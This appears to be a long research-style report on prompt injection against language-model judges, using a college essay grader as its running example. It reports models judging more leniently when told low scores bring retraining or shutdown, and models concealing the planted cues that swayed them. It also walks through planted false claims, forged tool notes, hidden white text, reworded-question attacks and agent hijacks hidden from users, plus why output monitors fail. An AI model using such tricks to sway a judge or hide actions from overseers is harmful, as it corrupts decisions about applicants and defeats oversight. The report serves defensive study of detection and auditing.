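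### What might explain the difference

Thornton suggests that code reviewers resist false comments because they can compare the comments with the code, whereas a scientific review depends more on subjective judgement. The forensic experiment fits this explanation, since the false label stopped swaying Gemma once it could see the photographs. The résumé experiment fits too, since the résumés contained nothing that could confirm or refute the praise. But Liu and Gao's results show that being able to check isn't enough, because their models accepted assurances that the code in front of them contradicted.

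Part of the reason may be the apparent source of the claim. Thornton's comments came from the code, whose author might be careless or dishonest. Liu and Gao's notes appeared to come from an analysis tool, and Breitinger and colleagues' note also imitated one. A model may reasonably trust a tool more than an author, but then an author who can imitate the tool gains the same trust.

How close the decision is probably matters as well. The commercial models Thornton tested found about nine in ten flaws without help, which suggests most of the flaws were obvious. Ten identical résumés give a judge no reason to prefer anyone, so even a weak claim can decide the outcome. Liu and Gao used functions from real software, which are harder to assess than short invented programs.

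Tests that use fixed claims may also understate what a determined attacker can do. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's *ALIBI* (2026), a fixed false comment reversed between 2.6% and 17.3% of four code reviewers' correct verdicts. Claims that were tailored to each reviewer's reasoning and couldn't be checked from the code reversed over 90%. Thornton did not test tailored claims. His result is good evidence that current commercial models don't simply believe a comment about obviously flawed code, but it doesn't show that the college's grader would ignore an invented study. Subramanian's fake citations, which changed about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts, are closer to that case.

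### Is a visible lie prompt injection?

Someone might object that a false claim in plain view is ordinary dishonesty. If every such lie counts as prompt injection, the term no longer refers to a weakness specific to language models.

Researchers disagree about whether planted claims count as prompt injection. Breitinger and colleagues reserve "injection" for content that acts on its reader, and classify a false claim as modified evidence, a much older problem. Choi and colleagues count forged provenance as indirect prompt injection because the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data. They distinguish it from the hidden résumé claims that Zhang and colleagues call data injection. Baxi and colleagues call a single sentence of praise an injection. Thornton distinguishes code comments from prompt injections in one passage because comments are legitimate input, but in another he calls his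 misleading comments a form of indirect injection.

The objection holds for visible false claims. An applicant who invents a survey has lied, and the college can punish that under its existing rules on dishonesty. The objection is less convincing for text that only the model will read, and it fails for text forged to look as if it came from the college, because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of its input the college supplied.

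A filter that looks for instructions won't stop planted claims. In Choi and colleagues' test, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 forged records. Telling the judge to be sceptical is easy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. When misleading comments were present, Thornton's models missed 14 flaws that they caught otherwise. A warning to treat comments as untrusted reduced that number to 4. Liu and Gao's most promising change of wording presented assurances as claims to verify, but it failed when they repeated the test on new code.

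Checking claims in a separate step worked better. Liu and Gao used one call to have a model compare each note with the code, then showed the reviewer which notes were inconsistent with it. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not reduce it when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. The college could use the same method for claims that can be disproved from the essay itself, such as a promise of three studies when the essay discusses only one. This check would not catch an invented survey, which somebody would have to compare with outside records.

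To handle bare praise, the college can add a rule to the rubric that assertions about the essay's own quality earn no points. It can then test whether the grader follows the rule by adding such an assertion to essays that have already been graded. Removing all unsupported claims before grading would be a mistake, because a missing source is a reason to deduct points for evidence.

Forged provenance is mainly a problem for the software around the judge. If admission depends on an examiner's earlier mark, the program should take that mark directly from the database and never from text the judge has read. If the judge must see both the mark and the applicant's text, the college can add a random code that applicants can't predict to its own field names. In Choi and colleagues' simple JSON questions, this reduced successful forgeries to between 0% and 3%. In their complete agent tasks, it only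 reduced them from 49.1% to 28.7%, because an agent that added up a list still included the forged entries.

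## What checks on the output can and cannot show

If planted text sometimes changes a judge's verdicts, the operator might try to catch the bad ones before anyone acts on them. Output checks are attractive because they leave the judge unchanged and work with any supplier's model. The table lists six common kinds of check and what each could do for the college.

| Output check | What it can catch | What it misses |
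|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A missing grade, or 5 points where the rubric allows 4 | Any wrong grade within the rubric's limits |
| Harmful content | Abuse or private data in the feedback letter | An undeserved grade, which contains nothing harmful |
| Permitted actions | An attempt to email another applicant's file | An undeserved "admit", because the grader must be able to admit people |
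| Unusual scores | A sudden run of perfect tens | Small increases, and weak essays raised to an average grade |
| Stated reasons | Reasons that mention planted text or contradict the grade | Plausible reasons for a grade that planted text produced |
| A second model reading the verdict | A grade that does not follow from the reasons | False reasons that only the essay could expose |

### Correct form, wrong decision

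Format checks are easy to run, and they catch failures that can otherwise go unnoticed. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a pipeline that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. It contains a language-model judge and a fixed rule that can flag a transaction without the judge. In their first runs, the server silently cut off long prompts. When they recreated this with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, but the pipeline kept flagging transactions because the rule still worked. A check for missing verdicts would have revealed the problem at once.

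A check on the output's form does not catch a wrong verdict in the right form. In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 228 open-source programs that act on answers from the decision model Jev. They altered text that an outsider could control, such as a web page or a document, and compared the program's decisions before and after the change. The decision changed in 1,853 of 2,273 cases (81.5%), while Jev's answers kept the required form.

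In one example, a trading program uses Jev to rate market news and acts on a warning if Jev's confidence is at least 0.5. Jev rated the original news as negative with a confidence of 0.70. After the manipulation it still rated the news as negative, but with a confidence of 0.16, so the program ignored the warning. A check on the label would have found no change, and both confidence values lie in the permitted range.

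The 81.5% is not comparable with Wu and Lim's 1.8% for Jev. Wu and Lim used fixed texts and counted only cases in which Jev took the action the attacker wanted. Luo and colleagues tailored the text to each program, refined it using the program's reactions, and counted any changed decision. Some of their methods also left out or reordered information, so a few of the changes may have been reasonable responses to different evidence. The weakness is not limited to Jev. On ten of the programs, the manipulated texts changed about 80% of decisions with Jev and between 51% and 67% with nine language models, even though Luo and colleagues had developed the texts against Jev.

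Taking a majority vote over three answers from the judge, Jev, reduced the share of changed decisions only from 78.7% to 77.6%. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but planted text tends to push every run in the same direction.

Filters for harmful content and lists of permitted actions do not stop an undeserved "admit" either, because many honest essays earn the same verdict.

### The limit on any output check

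A check that receives only the output, however sophisticated, cannot distinguish a manipulated judgment from an honest one when their outputs are identical. Suppose the judge awards 3, 3 and 1 points to an honest essay, and awards the same points for the same stated reasons to a weak essay with a planted sentence. The check must flag both essays or neither.

Outputs from honest and manipulated cases are seldom identical on the whole, since high grades may be more common among the manipulated ones. Let P₀ be the distribution of outputs in honest cases and P₁ the distribution in manipulated cases. A check amounts to a set A of outputs that raise an alarm. Its false-positive rate is P₀(A), the share of honest cases it flags, and its true-positive rate is P₁(A), the share of manipulated cases it flags. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference that any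 set of outputs can produce:

TV(P₁, P₀) = max |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|, taken over all sets A.

It follows directly that

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. At 0, a check that catches 30% of manipulated cases also flags 30% of honest ones, which is no better than flagging cases at random.

This is a standard result in hypothesis testing. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to bound how much an attacker can learn from generated data, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to software that monitors AI agents. A related limit applies to the AUROC, the probability that a check gives a random manipulated case a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*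 (2023) shows that a detector of machine-written text can have an AUROC of at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, and constructs a case in which a detector reaches that limit.

Replacing a simple rule with a large language model does not raise the limit, because the limit depends on the outputs and not on what examines them. Giving the monitor more information can raise it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* points out that the limit applies to everything the monitor receives, including reference records. If the college compared each grade with the applicant's school marks, the limit would depend on the joint distributions of grades and marks, which might differ more than the distributions of grades alone. But the college would then be checking more than the output, and the comparison would also raise suspicion about honest applicants who had improved.

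### Flagging unusually high scores

A numerical example shows how much a score check can achieve. Suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution, that planted text adds one standard deviation, and that the people who use it are otherwise typical applicants. The check flags every score in the range that only the top 5% of honest scores reach, which begins 1.645 standard deviations above the honest mean. A manipulated score lands there with probability

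1 − Φ(1.645 − 1) ≈ 0.26,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are manipulated, the check catches 26 of the 100 manipulated cases and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only one alarm in twenty is correct, and the 495 people under suspicion are the honest applicants with the best scores.

The total variation distance in this example is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or about 0.38, but the check's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by only 0.26 − 0.05 = 0.21. The college could reach the 0.38 limit by flagging every score more than half a standard deviation above the honest mean. It would then catch 69 manipulated cases but wrongly flag about 3,055 honest ones, so only one alarm in 45 would be correct. When manipulation is rare, the threshold with the largest difference between the two rates may therefore not be the most useful.

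Assuming that manipulators are typical applicants also makes the check look more effective. Suppose instead that, without the planted text, their scores would have averaged one standard deviation below everyone else's. If the text raises each of their scores by one standard deviation, their scores have the same distribution as everyone else's. The total variation distance is then zero, and no check on the scores can do better than chance. The applicant whose weak essay rises from 5 points to 7 is closer to this case, since a 7 is an ordinary grade.

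Groups of scores can reveal more than single ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the total variation distance approaches 1 as a detector receives more samples from the same source. In the original example, suppose the college knew that ten essays came from one coaching agency, and that the agency planted text either in all of them or in none. The distance for the batch would then be 2Φ(√10/2) − 1, or about 0.89. A high average from one agency would be a good reason to inspect its files, though good coaching could also explain it.

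Pooling scores hardly helps to detect manipulation when the manipulators act separately. If 1% of 10,000 scores rise by one standard deviation, the mean rises by only about as much as its random error.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A judge's written reasons contain more information than its score, so in principle they could better separate honest cases from manipulated ones, for example by mentioning the planted text. But in the Wharton grading study, Wanjura and colleagues found that frontier models mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials with a planted instruction, even though these models usually resisted the instruction.

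The models mentioned the instruction far more often when it was in the middle of the paper (4.1% of trials) than when it was at the beginning or the end (0.1%). They mentioned the single-sentence instruction in 2.3% of trials and the long paragraph in 0.6%. The long paragraph also told the model not to mention it, which may explain some of this difference.

Whether a model mentioned the instruction had little to do with how much the instruction influenced it. Claude Opus 4.5, whose grades hardly changed, mentioned it in 0.1% of trials. GPT-4o mini, whose grades rose the most, never mentioned it. A mention is a good reason for the college to open the file, but the absence of one could mean that the model resisted the instruction, obeyed it, or received an essay without one.

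The judge's reasoning might reveal the influence even if its final explanation does not. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning, or trace, before they answer. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every response first with a neutral system prompt and then with three others. The system prompt is the part of the input that holds the operator's instructions. The other three prompts each added a remark that models with low scores would face retraining or permanent shutdown, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

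All three judges became more lenient on average, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety datasets. The largest effect in the main results was a drop of 9.8 points, when a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model labelled 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the remark about wide release. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of this model's reasoning traces and found no mention of the consequences.

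The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Gupta and colleagues searched for a fixed list of words and phrases, so they would have missed any trace that discussed the consequences in other words. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if thousands of traces about dangerous requests never contained either word, so the search may have failed. The paper's detailed results also add up to only about 3,460 judgments by this model with the three remarks, not 4,560.

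The experiment also did not test prompt injection, because the remark was in the system prompt and not in submitted text. A model may pass over a remark from the operator as background but comment on a command in the middle of an essay because it is out of place. The shift in verdicts is evidence that context can sway a judge, but it does not show how often a trace would reveal a planted sentence.

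In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested something somewhat closer to injection by placing false labels directly after the texts being judged. Six models, all now old, chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. In one test, the researchers labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points on creative writing, but neither model ever mentioned the dates.

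Two models mentioned the dates more often on factual questions, Gemma 3 in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, but the swap still changed their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons. Some preference for recent answers is reasonable on factual questions, where old information may be out of date, so not all of the shift there is an error. That preference is harder to defend for a short story. A short reason also has to leave things out, and the models might have mentioned the dates more often if asked for a full list of factors.

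In a pipeline with several components, the model that writes the reasons may not have made the decision. Chaughule and colleagues switched the parts of their Bitcoin pipeline on and off in different combinations to calculate how much each contributed to flagging transactions, and the fixed rule accounted for about 94%. An analyst who read the language model's legal explanation would have learned little about why the pipeline flagged a transaction.

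Reasoning traces are more useful when planted text asks for a specific action. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed tasks up to the moment an agent read a planted instruction, then cut off its reasoning at various points and had it continue several times from each. If all the continuations obeyed, or all refused, the reasoning up to that point had already settled the outcome. In simulated banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning removed about 55% of the uncertainty that existed, when the agent first read the instruction, about whether it would obey.

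They compared several monitors with the best possible prediction from the same partial reasoning. Monitors based on cheaper models did significantly worse than that prediction in all 15 comparisons, but those based on stronger models did so in only 3 of 18. These monitors were given the planted instruction and only had to predict whether the agent would follow it, which is easier than the task a real operator faces. Another monitor, which was not given the instruction separately, examined what the agent did in simulated continuations and also came close to the best possible prediction.

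A plan to transfer money to a stranger stands out in a model's reasoning trace, but reasoning that an essay deserves 3 points for evidence doesn't, because the model could write the same sentence when no injection is present.

A model's internal state may show signs of an injection that its output does not. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a method for translating the internal state of medical language models into words, and reports that the translations exposed planted instructions even when the answers showed no trace of them. A separate model read the translations without the original input, so the planted text could not reach it directly. This method goes beyond checking the output and requires access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give customers.

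### A second model that reads the verdict

The college could also ask a second model whether the first model's grade and reasons make sense. This would catch a grade of 3 for evidence given alongside a statement that the essay contains no evidence. But unless the second model also received the essay, it would not catch an invented statement that the essay cites two good studies.

In Chaughule and colleagues' pipeline, a check of this type ran whenever the judge flagged a transaction. It used a language model to assess whether the legal clauses the judge had cited supported the flag. The check received no facts about the transaction's behaviour, so it could not tell a false alarm from a justified one. It cancelled most of the judge's flags, which looked like a good result because all of those flags were on lawful transactions. In a related test, it let through only 32 of 600 flags from one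 judge and none from another, and a check that rejects nearly every flag will cancel many false alarms whatever its input.

Checking that a quotation is real did not solve the problem either. Chaughule and colleagues took cases that clearly broke a rule, kept the facts the same, and replaced the relevant clauses with clauses about other offences. The pipeline's usual judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, still flagged 90% of the cases. It quoted an irrelevant clause word for word as its legal basis in 50 of its 123 flags, and a larger Llama model did so in 103 of its 138 flags. All of these quotations passed the pipeline's check, which only tested whether the quoted words appeared in the source.

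A second model may also copy the verdict it is supposed to check. Chaughule and colleagues gave judges a risk score that contradicted plain facts, such as a low score for an obvious violation or a high score for lawful conduct. The usual judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16% for the larger Llama. The prompt told the judges to match their verdict to a risk level based on the score, so they were partly following instructions when they copied it. A neutral prompt reduced the score's effect, but the score still changed the share of cases the usual judge flagged by 48 percentage points.

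The college should therefore not tell the second model that the first awarded 7 points, but withholding the number may not be enough. When Chaughule and colleagues hid the score, the evidence that another model had gathered while seeing the score still indicated whether it was high or low, with an AUROC of 0.80. The first judge's reasons would probably reveal its grade in the same way, since a judge that awards full marks for evidence will usually describe the evidence as strong.

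A second model that also reads the essay can check those reasons, but it helps only if it resists the text that fooled the first judge. Such a model doesn't have to be expensive. When Subramanian planted a note for the evaluator, he found no statistically significant difference in resistance between the five most resistant decision models and the generative judges.

### When a successful attack is visible

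Output checks work much better when a successful attack produces something that honest cases almost never do. In Wu and Lim's runs, for example, the two distributions in the bound hardly overlapped. Jev never chose the attacker's tool in the clean runs, so an alarm on every such choice would have caught all the successful attacks with no false alarms in those runs.

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev as a detector on the same public set of attacks, InjecAgent. They had a small Qwen model act as the agent and asked Jev whether the agent's next action followed an instruction from a tool result instead of the user's task. The agent had obeyed the planted instruction in 17 of the 136 test cases. Jev achieved an AUROC of 0.988, which means it ranked about 24 of the 2,023 possible pairs of one hijacked and one clean case in the wrong order.

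Jev had more than the output to check, because it also received the user's task and the tool result containing the planted instruction. It could therefore compare what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted and what the agent did. A college could make a similar comparison by giving a checker the whole essay, including any planted instruction. But a grade that matched the instruction would prove less, because a dishonest applicant would ask for a high grade and a good essay would deserve one anyway.

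A high AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms either. When Guo and colleagues flagged every case to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.5, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.641 out of 1. On another set of attacks, Tensor Trust, adjusting the threshold with labelled cases raised F1 from 0.095 to 0.928. They recommend using about ten labelled examples to set the threshold. An operator can label hijacked actions by inspecting what the agent did, but the college cannot label its past grades this way because nobody knows which ones resulted from planted text.

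A check can catch even a visible action only if it covers the place where the action appears. The company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents through planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the results.

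In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the agent's actions against the attacker's target, and a language model assessed whether the reply showed any sign of the attack. Seven scenarios counted the action alone, so not all 8,648 successes required concealment. In the successful attacks that did, a user who read only the reply would have had no warning, but the program found the harmful action in the agent's record of tool calls.

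The success rates are hard to translate into real risk. Participants knew the exact action they had to cause and could read the preceding conversation, which few real attackers can do. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That description is too strong, because participants submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts for scoring and the rates count the rest as failures. A more skilled attacker might also succeed more often than the average participant.

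An essay grader leaves no such record of forbidden actions. Guo and colleagues found that, for some other failures, a check improved greatly once it received the reference it was missing. For example, Jev's AUROC for detecting privacy leaks rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when it received the list of secrets the agent was supposed to keep. For an essay grader, the missing reference is the grade the essay would have earned without the planted text, and the college can only estimate this by having the essay graded again.

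## Measuring influence by judging the same case again

The college can estimate how far planted text moved a grade by changing one condition and having the same judge grade the essay again. This is called counterfactual re-evaluation, and it provides a comparison that a single output cannot. The college can remove a suspect passage, replace the essay with a neutral restatement of its facts, or change the reference answer if the task has one.

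Everything else has to stay the same, including the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' average severity differed by up to 219 points, although they agreed with human scores about equally well. If the college graded the original essay with one model and the altered version with another, it might measure this difference in severity instead of the planted text's influence.

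### Removing a suspect passage

Let S(x) be the average grade for an essay x over several runs. The removal test estimates the influence of a passage m as

S(x) − S(x without m).

*CausalArmor* (2026) calls this leave-one-out ablation and uses it to protect agents. A successful injection has to make a piece of outside text override the user's request, so an unusually large effect from outside text is suspicious. This reasoning doesn't work for a grader, because the essay is outside text that is supposed to determine the grade.

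Suppose the weak essay gets 7 points with the planted remark about two examiners and 5 without it. The remark added 2 points and deserved none. But an honest essay could also fall from 7 to 5 if the college removed its paragraph on two real studies. The test measures how much a passage changed the score, and somebody still has to decide whether it should have. This is easy when the passage is praise or a demand for full marks. It is harder when the passage cites an invented survey, because the test shows that the survey affected the score but not that it was invented.

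The test works best on hidden text, because an applicant has no good claim to points for words that no reader can see. If comparing the page with the extracted text reveals a paragraph in white type, the college can grade the essay with and without it.

Often the college doesn't know which passage to suspect. It could remove each sentence of a 40-sentence essay in turn, but at the usual 5% significance level about two sentences would seem to matter by chance. If an applicant planted the same claim twice, removing either copy might leave the grade at 7, so neither test would find anything. Removing whole paragraphs catches more of these repetitions but also deletes more honest evidence.

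### Restating the facts

In the restatement test, a separate model rewrites the essay as a plain list of its arguments and evidence. One entry might record that the essay claims shop takings rose in another town but names no source. The judge then grades the list. If a command or self-praise raised the original grade, and the list leaves it out, the grade should fall.

Essays without injections may also lose points this way, since a list is less persuasive than good prose, so the college needs to know how much they usually lose. If they lose half a point on average and the suspect essay loses 2, only the remaining 1.5 points need an explanation. The comparison has to exclude the points for language because the list no longer contains the applicant's own writing.

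*AttriGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to agents. It checks whether an action follows from the user's request or depends on outside text more than the request warrants. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), *AttriGuard* does this by running the agent again with a version of the outside text that has less power to direct the agent. An action that appears only with the original text is suspect. Here too, agents are the easier case, because a user's request to pay a bill justifies a payment, but the college's request to grade an essay doesn't justify any particular grade.

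The test's weak point is that the restating model reads the same planted text as the judge. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text made models write reassuring summaries of an intrusion. If the restating model describes weak evidence as strong, both versions of the essay will get the same high grade. The restating model will also keep an invented survey, because it treats the survey as one of the essay's facts. An examiner therefore has good reason to read an essay whose grade drops a lot, but a small drop is weak evidence that the essay is clean.

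### Changing the reference answer

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for judges that mark short answers against a reference answer, such as the name of a city. The test doesn't require identifying a suspect passage first. The judge grades each submission twice, first against the true answer and then against a deliberately false one, an unrelated word such as "Penguin". An honest correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If the judge accepts a submission both times, its verdict apparently doesn't depend on the reference answer, and the system flags the submission.

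| Graded against the true answer | Graded against the false answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | Correct |
| Accepted | Accepted | Attack |
| Rejected | Rejected | Wrong |
| Rejected | Accepted | Wrong |

The last outcome should be rare. It can occur if a wrong answer happens to match the false reference, or if the judge makes a mistake. A submission that fails the first grading counts as wrong regardless, so the operator needs to run a second grading only for submissions that pass the first.

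The test targets what Liu, Kondo and colleagues call blind attacks, which the attacker writes without knowing the true answer. In their notation, q is the question, â the submission and a the true answer, and an attack is blind if

EvalLLM(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â.

This means the true answer has no effect on the judge's verdict once q and â are fixed. They argue this covers the realistic cases, because someone who knew the answer could simply submit it.

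The test used 100 questions from each of six public question sets. Every question was paired with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, which was a rewording of the question with no answer in it. The table shows how many of the 600 attacks and 600 correct answers each judge marked correct, first with ordinary grading and then with the second grading added.

| Judge | Attacks credited, ordinary grading | Attacks credited, both gradings | Correct answers credited, ordinary grading | Correct answers credited, both gradings |
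|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

With OpenAI's larger models, the second grading stopped nearly every attack and wrongly flagged few honest answers. With Llama 3.1 8B it also stopped most attacks, but only because this judge accepted almost any answer, whatever the reference, so the second grading also flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers as attacks.

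These results are weaker evidence about prompt injection than they seem. The judge's ordinary instructions were to accept a submission if it "aligns with the question" and to reject it if it stated an answer other than the true one. A reworded question aligns with the question and states no answer, so a judge that accepted it was following its instructions. A better prompt might have stopped many of these attacks without a second grading. The second grading also changed more than the reference answer. Its prompt included an explicit instruction to accept paraphrases of the question, so it partly worked as a detector for this one attack. Liu, Kondo and colleagues chose rewording because ordinary planted instructions had failed against modern models in their early trials, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method catches planted instructions that do work.

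### When the judge ignores the reference answer

The test assumes that a judge that sees no planted text will follow the reference answer, even an absurd one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges often rely on their own knowledge instead. They gave 13 models correct answers together with false references. The judges' task was to compare each answer with the reference, so they should have rejected these answers. When the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, GPT-5 still accepted between 1% and 8% of the correct answers, depending on the question set. GPT-4o accepted between 1.5% and 14.5%, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model between 8% and 77%. The Qwen model did worst on science questions, where it was presumably confident about the facts.

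Each of these acceptances could make counterfactual evaluation flag an honest correct answer as a suspected attack. GPT-4o made fewer of these errors when Lee and colleagues used plausible false answers instead of random ones, wrongly accepting at most 6.3% of correct answers on any question set. But the error rates rose for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so an operator should try both kinds on known honest answers. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference made it follow false references more often but didn't solve the problem.

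Partial marks complicate the comparison further. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark physics answers against solutions with deliberate errors, such as a reversed sign. Human markers had given 652 of the answers full marks. With the false solutions, the models took away an average of between 29% and 60% of the marks for these answers, compared with 4% to 12% otherwise. Many correct answers still kept some marks, perhaps partly because the instructions allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method. Flagging every submission that receives marks in both gradings would therefore mean accusing many honest students.

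An essay on closing a high street has no reference answer to falsify. The college could instead grade it using the rubric for a different essay question, under which even a good essay should score badly. If the essay kept its full marks, the grader would not be responding to the rubric. But this test would miss planted text that adds one point under either rubric, because the grade would still fall when the rubric changed.

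A judge can also fail to respond to a change in the case for reasons unrelated to planted text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 493 pairs of model-written responses, in which one response satisfied a rubric and the other violated it. The judge changed its verdict in the right direction for only 37.7% of pairs, gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%, and preferred the wrong one in 17.8%. An unchanged verdict from such a judge is little evidence of an attack.

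### How many runs a comparison needs

Judges vary from run to run, so a difference between two grades may be chance. Suppose that repeated grades for the same text have a standard deviation σ, and that the college wants to detect a shift of δ points. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The number of runs it needs for each version is then approximately

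n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The frontier models in the Wharton study raised their grades by 2.6 points out of 100 on average. With σ = 5, detecting a shift of this size takes

n = 2 × 25 × 7.84 / 6.76 ≈ 58

runs with the planted text and another 58 without it. Halving the shift to 1.3 points would quadruple the number to about 232.

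The noise depends on the model, the task and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Verdicts can still vary at temperature 0. When Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark short physics answers five times at this setting, 89% to 93% of the answers received the same mark every time. When the same model graded 60 scripts of five essays each, no script received the same total in all six runs. The totals had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and the total for a single script varied by up to 15 marks. With σ = 3, the example needs 21 runs instead of 58.

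Other judges are steadier. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature 0. The average standard deviation was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. But a judge that always gives identical text the same grade may still change that grade after a small, irrelevant edit. Before blaming a suspect sentence for a lost point, the college should remove a few harmless sentences of similar length and check whether the grade changes.

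Grading the essay more times makes the estimate steadier but doesn't make the grade more correct. Sunkavalli found that most judges needed only one or two gradings to be self-consistent, but that averaging further runs didn't bring them as close to human scores as a second trained human would be. The clean grade therefore estimates what this judge would have given without the planted text, which may differ from what the essay deserves.

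### Why audits are the better use

Counterfactual evaluation with a false reference answer can work on a single case because the expected change, from acceptance to rejection, is as large as possible. A shift of 2.6 points is much harder to detect. If the college tested 10,000 essays with 58 runs per version, it would need 1.16 million gradings, even with only one suspect passage per essay. Suppose that 1% of the essays contain planted text that adds 2.6 points and that the passages removed from the others had no effect. The college would correctly identify about 80 of the 100 manipulated essays, but it would also wrongly conclude, by chance, that the removed passage had raised the grades of about 250 honest ones.

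An audit asks a more modest question, how much a given kind of planted text moves this grader on average. The auditor can plant the text in clean essays, so its location is known and removing it takes no honest evidence away. The runs can also be spread over many essays. If the text moves every essay by the same amount, 58 essays graded once in each version give the same precision as 58 runs of each version of one essay. If the influence itself varies between essays with a standard deviation of 5 points, the auditor needs

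(2 × 25 + 25) × 7.84 / 6.76 ≈ 87

essays, or 174 gradings. The result covers a range of essays and applies to the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't identify any applicant who cheated.

The same set of essays can reveal when the supplier has changed the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found a shift in severity every time. The largest was 133 points out of 1,000. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. An auditor should therefore grade the clean and the manipulated essays in the same period and with the same version, because the effect of a model update between the two rounds could be mistaken for the manipulation's influence or hide it.

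Asking several different models for a grade doesn't replace this comparison. Yeadon and colleagues found that, for short physics questions, five models disagreed most where their average mark was furthest from the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For essays the correlation was −0.28, so more disagreement didn't indicate a larger error. However, the human markers hardly agreed on how to rank the essays, which limits what any comparison with their marks can establish.

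### Reading the model's internal state

An operator who runs the judge on its own computers can look for signs of an injection inside the model, without grading anything twice. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of doing this on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All five require white-box access, the ability to read the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Commercial suppliers rarely allow this access.

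The methods measure different things. PIShield is a classifier trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on the others. The exposure probe was trained to recognise when an agent has just read an injection. The role confusion method tests whether the model represents outside text as if it came from the operator. J-Lens translates internal states into words and checks them for concepts related to attacks.

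For each model, Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 clean ones with the same layout. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply visibly followed the planted instruction. By that measure, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. They then calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, using the same clean prompts for comparison.

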